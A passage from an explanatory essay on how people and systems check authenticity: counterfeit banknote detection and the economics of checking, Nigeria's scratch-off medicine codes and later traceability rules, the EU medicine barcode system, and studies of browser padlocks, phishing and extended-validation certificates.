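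If any given note had a 14 in a million chance of being fake, someone who receives one or two notes a day would get a counterfeit about once every 100 to 200 years. A cashier who takes 120 notes a day would get one about every 600 working days. The consumers in the field study encountered 20 counterfeits in about 20 minutes.

This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), for at least two reasons. People who repeatedly search and find nothing become more likely to overlook a target when one appears. They also become more reluctant to say they have found one, which is sensible when nearly every alarm is false.

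The second reason alone could make a large difference. A cashier who judged notes at the till as cashiers did in the test would reject about six genuine notes a day, which few shops would tolerate. If the cashier instead rejected one genuine note in 1,000, or about one every eight days, and d′ stayed at 2.8, the share of fakes caught would fall from 88% to about 40%. For a consumer with a d′ of 2.2 who also rejected one genuine note in 1,000, it would fall from 79% to about 18%.

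These figures are only illustrative because they rely on the bell curves behind d′, which are least reliable at such extreme rates. A cashier who has doubts can also look again before refusing a note, and a very crude fake would stand out however rare fakes were. Still, the calculation shows that the share of fakes people catch can be less than half as high in a shop as in a test, even if they are just as good at telling notes apart.

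Direct evidence from banknotes is harder to get. A test at the real frequency would need about 70,000 genuine notes for each fake, and at 6.3 seconds per note a participant would take around 125 hours to reach the first fake. The field study found the opposite pattern, with people catching a smaller share of the fakes in stacks that contained more of them. Van der Horst and colleagues suggest that participants looked less carefully once they had found as many as they expected, or thought that a second fake was unlikely to come soon after the first. Both explanations concern a short test in which people know there are fakes, so the result is weak evidence about how people check notes in shops.

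If people miss fakes because fakes are rare, telling them to be careful may not help. Van der Horst and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lau and Huang in which errors depended on how common the targets really were, not on what participants were told. The participants may not have believed the instructions, however, and other studies have found that expectations do matter. Lau and Huang suggested planting false targets so that searchers find something more often. For banknotes, this would mean that a central bank put fakes into circulation and rewarded people who reported them. Van der Horst and colleagues mention the idea but leave its legal problems to others.

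### Most people don't check at all

Outside such tests, few people look for fakes. In a Dutch survey that van der Horst and colleagues cite, 70% of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a banknote in the past five years. Central Banking's *Central banks struggle to publicise new banknotes* reports a figure of 66% from another survey for the Dutch central bank, and adds that these people did not intend to change. Only 14% of the consumers in the field study had checked a note in the previous six months, even though some of them were at a central bank's open day.

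Surveys like these miss the checks that people make without noticing, such as those set off by the feel of the paper. In another Dutch study, two researchers posing as customers paid in 30 shops with genuine notes altered to look suspicious. About half of the retailers checked the notes with their fingertips. Such checks take little time or effort, but they work only if a fake feels different enough to attract attention, and they don't test features that people can see only by tilting the note or holding it up to the light.

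According to DNB, the Dutch central bank, people look more closely at a banknote if they have received a counterfeit before, if the note feels strange or if they are dealing directly with another person. Someone selling a used bicycle to a stranger is therefore more likely than most people to tilt a 50-euro note, but may not know that the number should change colour.

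## How much checking people choose to do: dollars and Canadian colour notes

In the 1970s Canada almost eliminated passed counterfeits, which are fakes that enter circulation before anyone discovers them. From 1969 the Bank of Canada gradually replaced its notes with a multicoloured series, Scenes of Canada. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) reports that the rate of passed fakes fell by 99% for the $5, $10 and $20 notes, 98% for the $50 and 93% for the $100.

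The protection didn't last. Colour photocopiers went on sale in the mid-1970s and became a threat to banknotes in the following decade, according to the Bank of Canada Museum's *The Scenes of Canada $20 bank note and the birth of a series*. Counterfeiting of later Canadian notes peaked in 2004, at 1,292 fake $10 notes for every million genuine ones, as Moxley, Meubus and Brown (2007) report in *The Canadian Journey*. By 2023 the rate for all notes was about 7 per million, according to Currency News.

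Quercioli and Smith attribute Canada's success in the 1970s to colour being easy to perceive, so people could easily notice a fake. But the new notes were also harder to copy. According to the Bank of Canada Museum's *1969-1979*, earlier notes already had their own colours. The new ones added tints that faded into each other, which Moxley and colleagues say counterfeiters could not easily reproduce on an offset press. Quercioli and Smith also write that the change greatly raised the cost of counterfeiting. A forger without the right press made notes that looked wrong, so the Canadian figures cannot separate the two explanations.

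The timing is also uncertain for the $50 note. Quercioli and Smith date the peak in counterfeiting to 1975, the year the new version appeared. Moxley and colleagues place the surge in 1973, so part of the fall may have come before the new note.

### What a holder gains by checking

The Canadian case led Quercioli and Smith to build a model in which people choose how carefully to check. A person who receives a note picks the effort e that minimises

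e + κ(1 − V(e, q))δ(v)Δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | Effort spent on checking one note, expressed in money |
| q | Quality of the fakes |
| V(e, q) | Share of fakes this person catches; it rises with effort and falls with quality |
| v | Share of fakes that people in general catch |
| κ (kappa) | Share of the notes changing hands that are fake |
| δ(v) (delta) | Chance that the next person or bank to receive a fake catches it |
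| Δ (capital delta) | Face value of the note |

The second part of the formula is the expected loss. The holder loses the value of the note only if it is fake, the holder misses this, and the next recipient notices. If the next recipient also misses it, the holder has unknowingly passed on a fake and loses nothing.

One more unit of effort costs 1. It raises the share of fakes the holder catches by an amount written Vₑ, which saves κVₑδ(v)Δ on average. The holder should keep adding effort until the saving no longer exceeds the cost:

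1 = κVₑδ(v)Δ

Dividing both sides by VₑΔ gives

κδ(v) = (1/Vₑ) / Δ

The left side is the passed rate, the chance that a note is fake and its next recipient finds out. The term 1/Vₑ on the right is the marginal verification cost, the extra effort needed for a one-unit increase in the share of fakes caught. So the passed rate equals the marginal verification cost divided by the denomination.

The same condition explains why people check less when fakes are rare, since a smaller κ means a smaller saving. If 14 notes in a million are fake, the ECB's figure for 2025, even a perfect check of a 50-euro note saves only 0.07 cents on average. For someone whose time is worth €18 an hour, de Heij's six-second check costs 3 cents, more than 40 times as much. The check would have to take less than 0.14 seconds to save more than it costs.

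A six-second check is worthwhile once the chance of a fake is above about one in 1,700, as it may well be when a stranger is buying a bicycle. People who never check their change may therefore be making a reasonable choice. Choosing not to check is different from the prevalence effect, which concerns people who are already looking for fakes.

### How counterfeiters respond

Counterfeiters choose how good to make their fakes and whether to make any at all. Their profit is

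f(v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ

Here x is the number of notes a counterfeiter prints, f(v) is the share that gets into circulation, c(q) is the cost of making fakes of quality q, and ℓ is the expected loss from punishment. Better fakes get past more people but cost more, so the counterfeiter improves them until a further improvement would cost more than it brings in.

When counterfeiting is profitable, more people do it. Fakes become more common, so holders check more carefully and catch a larger share of them, until the profit is gone. When counterfeiters lose money, some quit, and holders check less. Checking alone can't eliminate fakes of a valuable note, because people would stop checking if there were none. Notes of very low value are safe even if nobody checks them, because the gain from counterfeiting them wouldn't make up for the risk of punishment.

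When many people check their notes, they deter counterfeiters, but one person's check adds almost nothing to that, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. But when others check more, a holder who accepts a fake is less likely to get rid of it, which is a reason to check. An early abstract, *Counterfeit $$$* (Quercioli and Smith, 2006), calls this a "hot potato" game, in which each person who catches a fake leaves the loss with whoever tried to spend it.

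### The model applied to a 20 and a 100 note

In Quercioli and Smith's example, making fakes of quality q costs q⁵, and catching a share v of them takes effort e = qv³. Catching the same share of fakes that are twice as good takes twice the effort, and each further gain in v takes more effort than the last. The police seize nothing, so f(v) is 1 − v. A counterfeiter prints two notes and expects a legal cost of 10.

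Making the fakes 1% better raises the production cost q⁵ by about 5%. Since v³ = e/q, it also lowers the share caught by about a third of 1%. At the best quality, the extra cost equals the extra revenue:

5q⁵ = 2Δv/3, or q⁵ = 2Δv/15

Profit must also be zero:

2Δ(1 − v) = q⁵ + 10

Putting the first equation into the second gives

v = (15/16)(1 − 5/Δ)

For a 20 note this is 0.9375 × 0.75, or about 0.70. For a 100 note it is 0.9375 × 0.95, or about 0.89. The share caught approaches 15/16, about 0.94, as the value of the note increases. (A caption in the paper gives this limit as 0.8, which does not match the formula.)

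| | 20 note | 100 note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes caught, v | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Quality of fakes, q | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| Checking effort, e | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Passed rate | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of notes that are fake, κ | 11.6% | 4.5% |

The last row also needs figures for banks. In the example, a quarter of notes go to a bank next, and banks catch 80% of fakes.

A counterfeiter who makes two fake 20s would take in 40 if both passed. Only about 30% pass, so the expected revenue is 11.9, which covers 1.9 for production and 10 for punishment. Fake 100s are better made, but people catch more of them because they put about three times as much effort into checking them. The share of fakes that pass in this example is hundreds of times higher than in reality, so the example is useful for showing the direction of each effect but not its size.

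### What happens when checking gets cheaper

When a central bank adds a feature that makes banknotes easier to check, people can end up putting less effort into checking. With the same effort as before, they would catch more fakes and counterfeiters would lose money. Some counterfeiters then quit, fakes become rarer, and people put in less effort until counterfeiting breaks even again.

Quercioli and Smith conclude that easier checking also lowers the quality of fakes and raises the share caught. If better quality fools fewer people than it used to, counterfeiters spend less on it. With lower costs, they can break even while selling fewer of their notes, so holders can catch a larger share.

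Their own example shows that this depends on how checking gets easier. The table compares two changes for the $20 note. One halves the effort of every check. The other changes the effort from qv³ to qv⁴, which reduces it by 30% for someone who catches 70% of fakes and by 90% for someone who catches only 10%.

| | Original | Every check at half the cost | Effort of qv⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort, e | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
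| Quality of fakes, q | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Share of fakes caught, v | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Share of notes that are fake, κ | 11.6% | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Halving the cost of checking halves the effort people put into it and the number of fakes, but the fakes are as good as before and people still catch 70% of them. With the other change, making a fake 1% better lowers the share caught by only a quarter of 1%, instead of a third of 1%. Counterfeiters therefore make worse fakes, and people catch slightly more of them. Both changes leave the holder better off, but a test that measured only the share caught would show little or no improvement.

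### How well the model fits American data

Americans must hand over all counterfeit dollars to the Secret Service. Quercioli and Smith used its records of about 8.5 million passed notes and 5.6 million seized ones (fakes confiscated before they entered circulation) from 1995 to 2004, along with some figures for other years.

| Note | Passed fakes per million notes in circulation, yearly average 1990–2007 | Share of fakes that entered circulation, 1995–2008 | Share of passed fakes made digitally, 1995–2004 |
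|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 19 | 67% | 81% |
| $10 | 71 | 60% | 72% |
| $20 | 72 | 47% | 77% |
| $50 | 50 | 38% | 75% |
| $100 | 81 | 36% | 43% |

The last two columns leave out fakes made in Colombia.

The model correctly predicts that a smaller share of high-value fakes gets through. Fake $100 notes entered circulation about half as often as fake $5 notes. If all fakes cost the same to make, a counterfeiter could break even by passing $100 notes only one-twentieth as often as $5 notes. The smaller observed difference makes sense if counterfeiters spend more on making $100 notes. The last column supports this explanation, because digital copies are usually cheaper to make.

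The model also predicts that passed fakes will be rare among both the lowest and highest denominations. The $1 note fits this prediction, with a rate of about 2 per million, but the $100 note had the highest rate. The predicted fall at the highest denomination does appear in Europe, where the rate for the 500-euro note was less than a tenth of the rate for the 200-euro note.

Multiplying the passed rate per transaction by the denomination gives an estimate of the marginal verification cost. Quercioli and Smith find that this cost is highest for the $100 note, at about a quarter of a cent, which is the value of half a second at $18 an hour.

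Counterfeits found by the Federal Reserve Banks, which examine the worn and surplus notes that commercial banks send them, suggest that people look less closely at small notes. Relative to how often the public finds fakes of each note, the Federal Reserve finds more fake $1 notes than fakes of any higher note up to the $50, even though fake $1 notes are the worst imitations and should be easy to catch earlier. Probably hardly anyone had looked at them. The pattern reverses at the $100, perhaps because bank tellers miss the best fakes.

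Changes over time are harder to interpret. Around 1970 the authorities seized about 90% of counterfeit dollars before they entered circulation, but by the 2000s they seized only about 20%. Quercioli and Smith attribute this to cheap digital copying, which lowered counterfeiters' costs. Chant (2004), in *Counterfeiting*, gives another reason for a similar change in Canada. Forgers with offset presses printed in bulk and stored their notes, which police could find in a raid, whereas forgers with inkjet printers make notes as they need them. The switch to inkjet printers would reduce seizures even if the public checked as carefully as before.

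### Do people behave as the model assumes?

In the model, nobody mistakes a genuine note for a fake, but consumers in the Dutch and German field study rejected about 8% of genuine notes as fakes. If each mistake cost them one cent in delay and embarrassment, the average cost would be 0.08 cents per note, more than the 0.07 cents a perfect check of a 50-euro note could save.

Some shops refuse a denomination altogether, an option the model does not include. In 2001 Canadians found fewer than three fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes, yet Chant reports that up to 15% of merchants in some areas refused all $100 notes. Moxley and colleagues report that, at the peak, about 10% of retailers nationwide had signs refusing them. These shops accepted no fake hundreds and spent no time checking, but they also turned away every customer paying with a real one.

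It is less clear whether people check more carefully when more money is at stake. *Knowledge and appreciation of euro banknotes in the Netherlands* (van Marwijk, Tollenaar and Verhulst, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 1,003 Dutch people, 55% of whom had never checked a note in their private lives. Of those who had, only 3% gave the denomination as a reason. Habit, strange-feeling paper and distrust of the person paying were more common reasons.

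This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because only about a third of respondents had held a note of €100 or more in the past year. Checking when the paper or the person seems suspicious also fits the model, since a fake is then more likely. The 2025 edition, *Kennis en waardering van eurobankbiljetten in Nederland* (van Marwijk, Tollenaar and Verhulst, 2025), found that 56% had never checked, a similar share to before. The most common reason for not checking was trust that the notes were genuine.

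People probably don't know how common fakes are. In five surveys between 2010 and 2019, 12% to 24% of respondents expected to receive a counterfeit within a year, according to *Confidence in Australian Banknotes* (2019), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. About 1,600 fakes a month were turning up in Australia, which is fewer than one a year for every thousand people. Respondents who had already received a fake were 23 percentage points more likely to expect another.

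About 5% of the notes that Australians hand in as suspected fakes are genuine. According to the paper, people hand in more of these genuine notes when the media report more separate counterfeiting incidents. The analysis allowed for the number of fakes found, so people seem to be reacting to the reports as well as to the fakes. A central bank could therefore see more checking after a burst of publicity even if the risk had not changed.

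### When policing replaces checking

Stronger policing makes counterfeiting less profitable, so some counterfeiters quit and the public has less reason to check. In the example, doubling the expected legal cost from 10 to 20 has these effects on the 20 note:

| | Legal cost of 10 | Legal cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes that are fake | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| Checking effort | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Share of fakes caught | 70% | 47% |
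| Chance of receiving a fake and missing it | 3.4% | 3.3% |

Fakes become almost half as common, but people miss a larger share of them, so the chance of accepting one hardly changes. Holders are still better off because the sum of their effort and expected loss falls from 0.89 to 0.47, with about two-thirds of that drop coming from reduced effort. Quercioli and Smith find that seizing more fakes before they circulate also leads people to catch a smaller share of the rest.

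In other models of offenders and inspectors, heavier punishment leads to less inspection and has no effect on crime (Rauhut 2009, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*). In the counterfeiting model, crime does fall, but policing and checking by the public still partly replace each other.

This complicates the explanation of the recent decline in Dutch counterfeits. According to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Decline in counterfeit euro banknotes in the Netherlands continues* (2026), retailers and the police may each be partly responsible. If the police caused much of the decline, the model predicts that retailers will gradually become less watchful, and a forger who then escapes the police will find counterfeits easier to spend.

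## Scratch-off codes on medicines in Nigeria

People buying medicine have more reason to check for fakes than people taking change, because a fake antimalarial can be fatal, while a fake banknote costs its holder at most its face value. Fake medicines are also harder to detect by sight or touch, since a tablet with no active ingredient can look and feel like a real one. Since 2010, Nigerians have been able to check some medicines by scratching a panel on the pack and texting the code underneath.

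Nigeria's medicines regulator, the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC), first piloted the service with a drug company, Biofem, and a technology firm, Sproxil. Taylor (2010), in *NAFDAC launches mobile anti-counterfeiting service*, links the growing effort against fakes to the deaths of 84 children the year before, after diethylene glycol, a toxic substitute, got into medicine. In January 2012 NAFDAC extended the service to all antimalarials and antibiotics.

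### How the service works

NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Procurement and the Management of the Mobile Authentication Service* (2018) set out the procedure:

1. The company that holds the registration for a medicine hires one of five approved technology firms, called providers. The provider asks NAFDAC to confirm in writing that the medicine is registered.
2. The company puts a label on the outside of every pack. Each label has its own code under a scratch-off panel, with a phone number beside it.
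3. The buyer scratches off the panel in the shop and texts the code to that number for free.
4. The provider's computer looks for the code in a database.
5. If the code is there, the buyer receives a reply that the product is genuine, with its name, registration number, batch number, expiry date and a helpline number. If it isn't, the reply is that the product is "not verifiable", and the buyer should call the contact centre named on the pack.

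The details in the reply matter because the buyer can compare them with the pack. If a forger moves a label from a cheap syrup to a fake antibiotic, the code is still valid, but the reply should name the syrup.

Copying a valid code is much easier than inventing one. *Assessing the Impact of Anti-Falsification Technology on Patient Choice of Prescription Medicines* (Anonye, 2023) describes 12-digit codes, which allow a trillion combinations. Even if a provider had 100 million codes in use, a forger who made one up would succeed only about once in 10,000 tries.

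### What the one-time rule prevents

Suppose a forger buys one genuine pack, scratches off the panel and prints the code on 1,000 fakes. If codes could be reused, everyone who texted this one would get a reply saying the medicine was genuine. Under NAFDAC's rules a code works only once, so only the first person gets that reply, and the rest should get one saying the code has already been used. If 100 of the 1,000 buyers text the code, one gets false reassurance and the other 99 get a warning. The 900 who don't text get no warning, although the texts may help NAFDAC find the seller.

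The rule is weaker against a forger with many unused codes. Buyers who never text throw away boxes with valid codes, and a forger who collected these boxes could put a different code on each fake. People who skip the check therefore make it slightly less reliable for everyone else.

A one-time code can also make a genuine medicine look fake. The guidelines call for both pharmacists and customers to scratch off the code and text it. If a pack has only one code, a pharmacist who checks it uses it up, and the customer who checks next gets a warning. The guidelines' list of standard replies doesn't include one for a used code.

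A forger could also avoid the database by printing a different phone number on the pack and setting it to answer "genuine" to every text. Calling the contact centre is no safer, since that number is on the pack too. Buyers can trust the reply only if they get the phone number from somewhere the forger doesn't control. NAFDAC publishes the providers' five real numbers on its website, but this helps only buyers who think to look there.

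### How many people use the codes

*The Potential of the m-Health Platform to Safeguard Public Health* reports the most encouraging figures, from a 2019 survey of 400 medicine users in Lagos. 91% knew of the service, and 53% of that group said they had used it before buying medicine. That is about 190 people, or 48% of the sample. Anonye cites a survey from south-western Nigeria in which only 65% knew of the service and 20% used it.

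Anonye surveyed 115 staff at four teaching hospitals, nearly half of them pharmacists, about medicines they had bought for themselves. Only 6% named the code alone as the most important proof that a medicine is authentic, while 20% named the printed registration number alone. Many others chose a combination of features. Asked separately what they checked when filling a prescription, 25% chose the text service and 60% the registration number. Ordinary patients may use the codes even less, because these respondents were health professionals and the study was meant to exclude anyone who had never used an authentication feature.

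The registration number is weak evidence by itself. NAFDAC gives one number to each product, not to each pack, so a forger can copy it with the rest of the label. People who rely on the number without looking it up make the same mistake as people who check the printed signature on a euro note.

Pharmacists have mixed feelings about the service. In *Mobile authentication service in Nigeria*, Oyetunde, Ogidan and colleagues (2019) surveyed 326 pharmacists and found that 53% were keen to use it. About 46% said they would check every medicine before dispensing it, and 48% said they would check only those from an unfamiliar source. Other pharmacists had complained that missing or wrong replies made their shops look like sources of fake medicine.

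All these figures depend on what people say they do or would do. Someone who texted a single code in 2013 could truthfully tell a researcher in 2019 that they had used the service. The closest thing to a measurement is one provider's remark to Oyetunde and colleagues that the service is profitable only if buyers query fewer than 5% of codes, because the provider pays for the messages.

The 5% is a limit on profitable use, not a count of texts, but it suggests that the providers expected few people to check. It is consistent with the Lagos survey if many people have used the service but seldom do. NAFDAC said in 2018 that authentication sometimes overwhelmed its drug information staff with calls, though some may have come from people whose texts had failed. Providers have to send NAFDAC monthly activity reports. Publishing the number of codes sold and queried would reveal more about actual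 use than another survey.

### What happened when researchers texted the codes

Gabel, Lächele and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria*, tested the medicines and the service. They and their Nigerian partners bought 260 samples of 13 medicines from licensed suppliers and large medicine markets in 2021 and 2022. A laboratory in Germany measured how much active ingredient each sample contained and, for most tablets, how well it dissolved.

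Only 46 samples had a code. One was from a provider not on NAFDAC's list, so the researchers left it out. In June 2023 they texted the other 45 codes from a phone in Nigeria, then sent 16 of them again.

| | Codes sent | "Genuine" | Other reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 45 | 42 | 1 (correctly, "expired") | 2 |
| Second text | 16 | 4 | 8 ("PIN used") | 4 |

The replies took 38 seconds on average, more than six times as long as de Heij allows for checking a banknote, and the buyer also has to scratch off the panel and type the code. This is still little time and effort for someone who buys an antibiotic once or twice a year.

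The content of the replies was a bigger problem. None of the 43 contained all the details that NAFDAC requires, and 21 contained only the statement that the product was genuine. A buyer who received one of those 21 could not have noticed a label moved from another medicine. Four replies had wrong details. Three of these were for different kinds of tablet from one Indian manufacturer, and each described the tablet as "Triclav Syrup". A buyer who read that carefully would have had good reason to reject a medicine that was probably authentic.

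In the second round of texts, the one-time rule did not work reliably. Eight of the 16 codes failed to produce the warning, and for four of those the provider confirmed the product as genuine again, as it would have for a buyer with a copied code. Sixteen codes are too few to estimate how common this failure is.

### Fakes without codes

The laboratory found four samples that were clearly fake, with none of the stated ingredients, and five that were probably fake, with less than half the stated amount of an ingredient. None of the nine had a code, so the results don't measure how well the service detects fakes.

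NAFDAC's rules required a code on eight of these nine. A buyer could have treated the missing code as a warning, but 71% of all the samples that should have had a code did not. Only 2 of the 64 made in Nigeria had one, compared with 36 of the 67 imports. All eight fakes were sold as chloroquine, cotrimoxazole or metronidazole. None of the 58 samples of these three medicines had a code, so a buyer who insisted on one would have rejected all 58, not only the fakes.

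Forgers can therefore leave the code off instead of copying one or setting up a false phone number, and their product will look like most others on the shelf. NAFDAC admitted in 2018 that companies had not fully adopted the service despite several deadlines. A public security feature on a banknote doesn't have this weakness, because every genuine note of the same design has it and a note without it is clearly fake.

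### What a pass proves

A reply of "genuine" means that the provider found the code in its database. If the code is not a copy and nobody has changed the contents, the pack comes from the company that registered the medicine. But the patient needs to know whether the tablets contain the right amount of the right drug, which the reply doesn't establish.

In Enugu and Anambra, authentic but badly made medicine was more common than fake medicine. A quarter of the samples, 66 of 260, failed the laboratory's tests, and only nine of those were fake or probably fake. The other 57 were substandard, meaning that a legitimate manufacturer had apparently made them but they did not meet the required standard. Of 22 samples of dexamethasone, a steroid, 21 failed, and NAFDAC later recalled those products. Medicines from licensed suppliers failed about as often as those from markets, although all four clear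 fakes came from markets.

Three of the 42 samples that the service confirmed as genuine also failed the tests, though none by a wide margin. That 7% failure rate is well below the 25% for all samples, so medicines with codes were better on average. The codes may account for little of the difference, because chloroquine and cotrimoxazole, two of the medicines with the most serious faults, had no codes.

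### The European system

In the European Union, the pharmacist checks the medicine. *Future Information Technology Tools for Fighting Substandard and Falsified Medicines* (Rasheed, Höllein and Holzgrabe, 2018) describes the rules for prescription medicines, which took effect in February 2019. The manufacturer prints a barcode with a unique code on each pack. The pharmacist scans it before handing over the medicine, and a coloured message on the screen shows whether the pack is safe to supply. The pharmacist then decommissions the code, which marks it as used.

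This makes the one-time rule much stronger. Once a pharmacist has scanned a pack, a forger can't reuse the code from its empty box. If two packs have the same code, the second should set off an alert when a pharmacy scans it, whereas in Nigeria somebody has to text both codes. The scanner compares codes equally well however rare fakes are, so the prevalence effect does not weaken that part of the check. Staff could still get used to dismissing alerts if most were false.

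Patients have only a tamper-evident seal to check, usually a sticker or a glued flap that tears when someone opens the box. An unbroken seal suggests that nobody has opened the box since it was sealed, but a forger can seal a box of fakes. The seal is useful mainly in combination with the barcode, because the scan identifies the box and the seal makes it likely that the manufacturer's tablets are still inside. A Nigerian scratch panel gives no such assurance about the tablets, because someone could replace them without touching the panel.

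The European system requires almost no effort from patients, and the law can make pharmacists scan every pack. As Oyetunde and colleagues point out, nobody can require consumers to send a text. But patients have to trust that the pharmacist has done the check, and the system doesn't protect people whose seller doesn't scan. This would be a serious gap in Nigeria, where many people buy medicine from market traders who may be unlicensed. Buyers who don't trust the seller need a check that the seller doesn't control, and a text message can provide one if the phone number is real.

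### Barcodes and registration numbers since 2024

Nigeria is now moving some of its checking to professionals too. In October 2024, NAFDAC issued regulations on tracing medicines (NAFDAC, 2024). They require companies to trace products through the supply chain, according to GS1 Nigeria's *NAFDAC Traceability Regulation Officially Gazetted*. GS1 promotes its own barcode standard as the way to do this. NAFDAC was still explaining the regulations to officials at a workshop in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025).

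Tracing can also help with substandard medicines, which a scratch code cannot detect. GS1's *NAFDAC locates 100% of recalled COVID-19 vaccine batch within 1 hour* (2025) describes how a laboratory warned NAFDAC about a compromised batch, and the agency used barcode records to quickly find where it had gone.

NAFDAC's latest advice to consumers, in a December 2026 video described in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), is to enter a medicine's registration number on the agency's website and compare the name, manufacturer and ingredients with those on the pack. This check avoids the problem of a false phone number if people get the web address from NAFDAC rather than the pack. But every pack of a product has the same registration number, so a good copy of a registered medicine will pass it.

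All four clear fakes in the Enugu and Anambra samples had a registration number. A buyer who looked up the numbers in NAFDAC's online register could have caught all four, because three were not listed and the fourth belonged to a different product. But the lookup also failed for 145 of the other 241 samples with a number, and only five of those 241 were probably fake, so the false-alarm rate was about 60%.

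Many of the failures probably came from gaps in the register, since NAFDAC was still adding numbers while the researchers analysed their data. The register may be more complete now. If a number can't be found, NAFDAC recommends checking it for typing errors, then either contacting the agency or not buying the product. In 2023 a buyer who refused such products would have turned away more than half of the medicines in the study. Some failures may also come from fake registration numbers. Manufacturers at a trade event in Lagos complained that slow approvals push some companies to use intermediaries, who may supply them with fake numbers, according to a November report, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A failed lookup can therefore mean a forged medicine, an incomplete register or a real manufacturer that an intermediary has cheated, and the buyer can't tell which.

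## Browser padlocks, website identity labels and origin labels on media

Medicine buyers in Nigeria have to scratch off a panel and send a text to check whether a pack is authentic. A web browser makes a similar check automatically whenever it opens a secure page. From the 1990s, browsers showed the result as a small padlock beside the address. Users only had to notice the padlock and know what it meant, but many did neither.

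### What the padlock certified

The padlock meant that a page had arrived over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the system that carries web pages. To use HTTPS, a website's owner needs a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues it after the owner proves control of the address, for instance by placing a particular file on the site. The browser checks the certificate and then encrypts the data it exchanges with the site, so a stranger on the same café wifi can't read or alter it.

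The padlock doesn't show whether the people who run a site are honest. Anyone who registers bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w, can get a valid certificate for that address. According to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords) use HTTPS, so they had the padlock too.

Most Chrome users in one survey thought the padlock meant more than a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American users of Google Chrome to choose one or more meanings for the icon. Of these users, 74% chose "the website is secure" and 51% chose "safe to enter data on the site" as a meaning. Only 11% chose a secure connection alone, while 59% chose it along with other meanings and 30% didn't choose it.

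The misunderstanding affected how people judged a site. Earlier in the survey, participants had judged an unfamiliar online shop from a picture. Among those who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88% of the people who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The padlock gave false security in the sense used in the Dutch banknote study, raising confidence without helping people spot a fake.

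### What people look at on a fake site

*Why Phishing Works*, a 2006 paper by Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, describes an experiment with 22 university staff and students. Each judged 19 working websites, 7 real and 12 fake, and explained their decisions aloud. They knew that some sites would be fake.

On average, participants caught 53% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25% of the real sites. Pooled, these rates give a d′ of about 0.8, far below the 2.2 for consumers who sorted whole euro notes. The most successful fake, a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at an address with two v's in place of the "w" in "West", fooled 20 of the 22 participants, and their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5.

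Seventeen participants cited the content of that page as a reason for their decision. Many liked its animated bear, and two thought a forger would not have bothered to copy it, although a web page's pictures and animations take almost no effort to copy. Six people clicked on a security company's logo, which opened a genuine page confirming the real bank's certificate. To notice the trick, they would have had to compare the address on the confirmation page with the one in their own address bar.

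Five participants never looked at the address bar or any other part of the browser outside the page, and they got the five lowest scores. Fifteen said they never noticed the browser's padlock. Some who did notice it gave more weight to a padlock shown inside the page, even though a forger can put any picture there.

Seventeen of the 22 people also rejected a genuine page from the stockbroker E*Trade. The page was hosted at another company's address and had no graphics because it was meant for phones. People seem to have been comparing sites with their idea of what a bank's site looks like, much as people compared brand-new banknotes with worn ones.

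Dhamija and colleagues point out that their study could not test whether people forget to check, because they had told participants to look for fake websites.

### Missing signs and a warning page

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out ordinary tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of a transaction. Some used their own accounts, and the rest played a customer with a test account. The researchers changed the site's security indicators at each of the last three logins. First they removed the padlock and "https". Then they removed the picture that the bank displayed above the password box to show that the site was genuine, which each customer had chosen when signing up. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page warning that advised against continuing.

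| What participants saw | Entered their password, all participants | Entered their password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture also missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

(The totals fall because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they could not confirm.)

The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in if their picture was missing, but nearly all of them logged in anyway. A notice in the picture's place said that the feature was being upgraded, and a real attacker could write the same notice. A missing sign is easy to explain away because signs sometimes go missing for innocent reasons.

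The table can't show exactly how much better the warning was, because everyone saw the three changes in the same order and some people may already have been suspicious when the warning appeared. Schechter and colleagues therefore decline to compare the clues with each other. A difference this large is still hard to explain by order alone, particularly as the second missing sign had stopped only two people.

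However, over a third of the people using their own accounts clicked through the warning. One participant said he ignored it because he then saw the right picture. A sign of authenticity can therefore do harm if people trust it more than a warning. In the earlier experiment, 15 of 22 participants accepted a small pop-up warning about a certificate without reading it.

To act on a missing sign, the user has to know that it should be there, remember it while trying to do something else, look in the right place and treat its absence as a reason to stop. A full-page warning removes most of these steps because the user has to respond to it before continuing. In a talk on their later research, Thompson and colleagues gave the example that drivers notice a "check engine" light when it comes on but would be less likely to notice that an "engine OK" light had gone out.

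### Company names in the address bar

A certificate for an address doesn't identify the company behind it. Extended-validation (EV) certificates were designed to do that. The certificate authority spends days or weeks checking that a legal entity owns the site, and charges more for doing so. Browsers used to display the entity's name and country beside the address, as in "PayPal, Inc. [US]".

A true label could still mislead. One researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another set up a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different American state from the well-known payments firm and obtained a certificate for it. Some labels were confusing even with no intent to deceive, as when the budgeting site Mint showed the name of its owner, Intuit.

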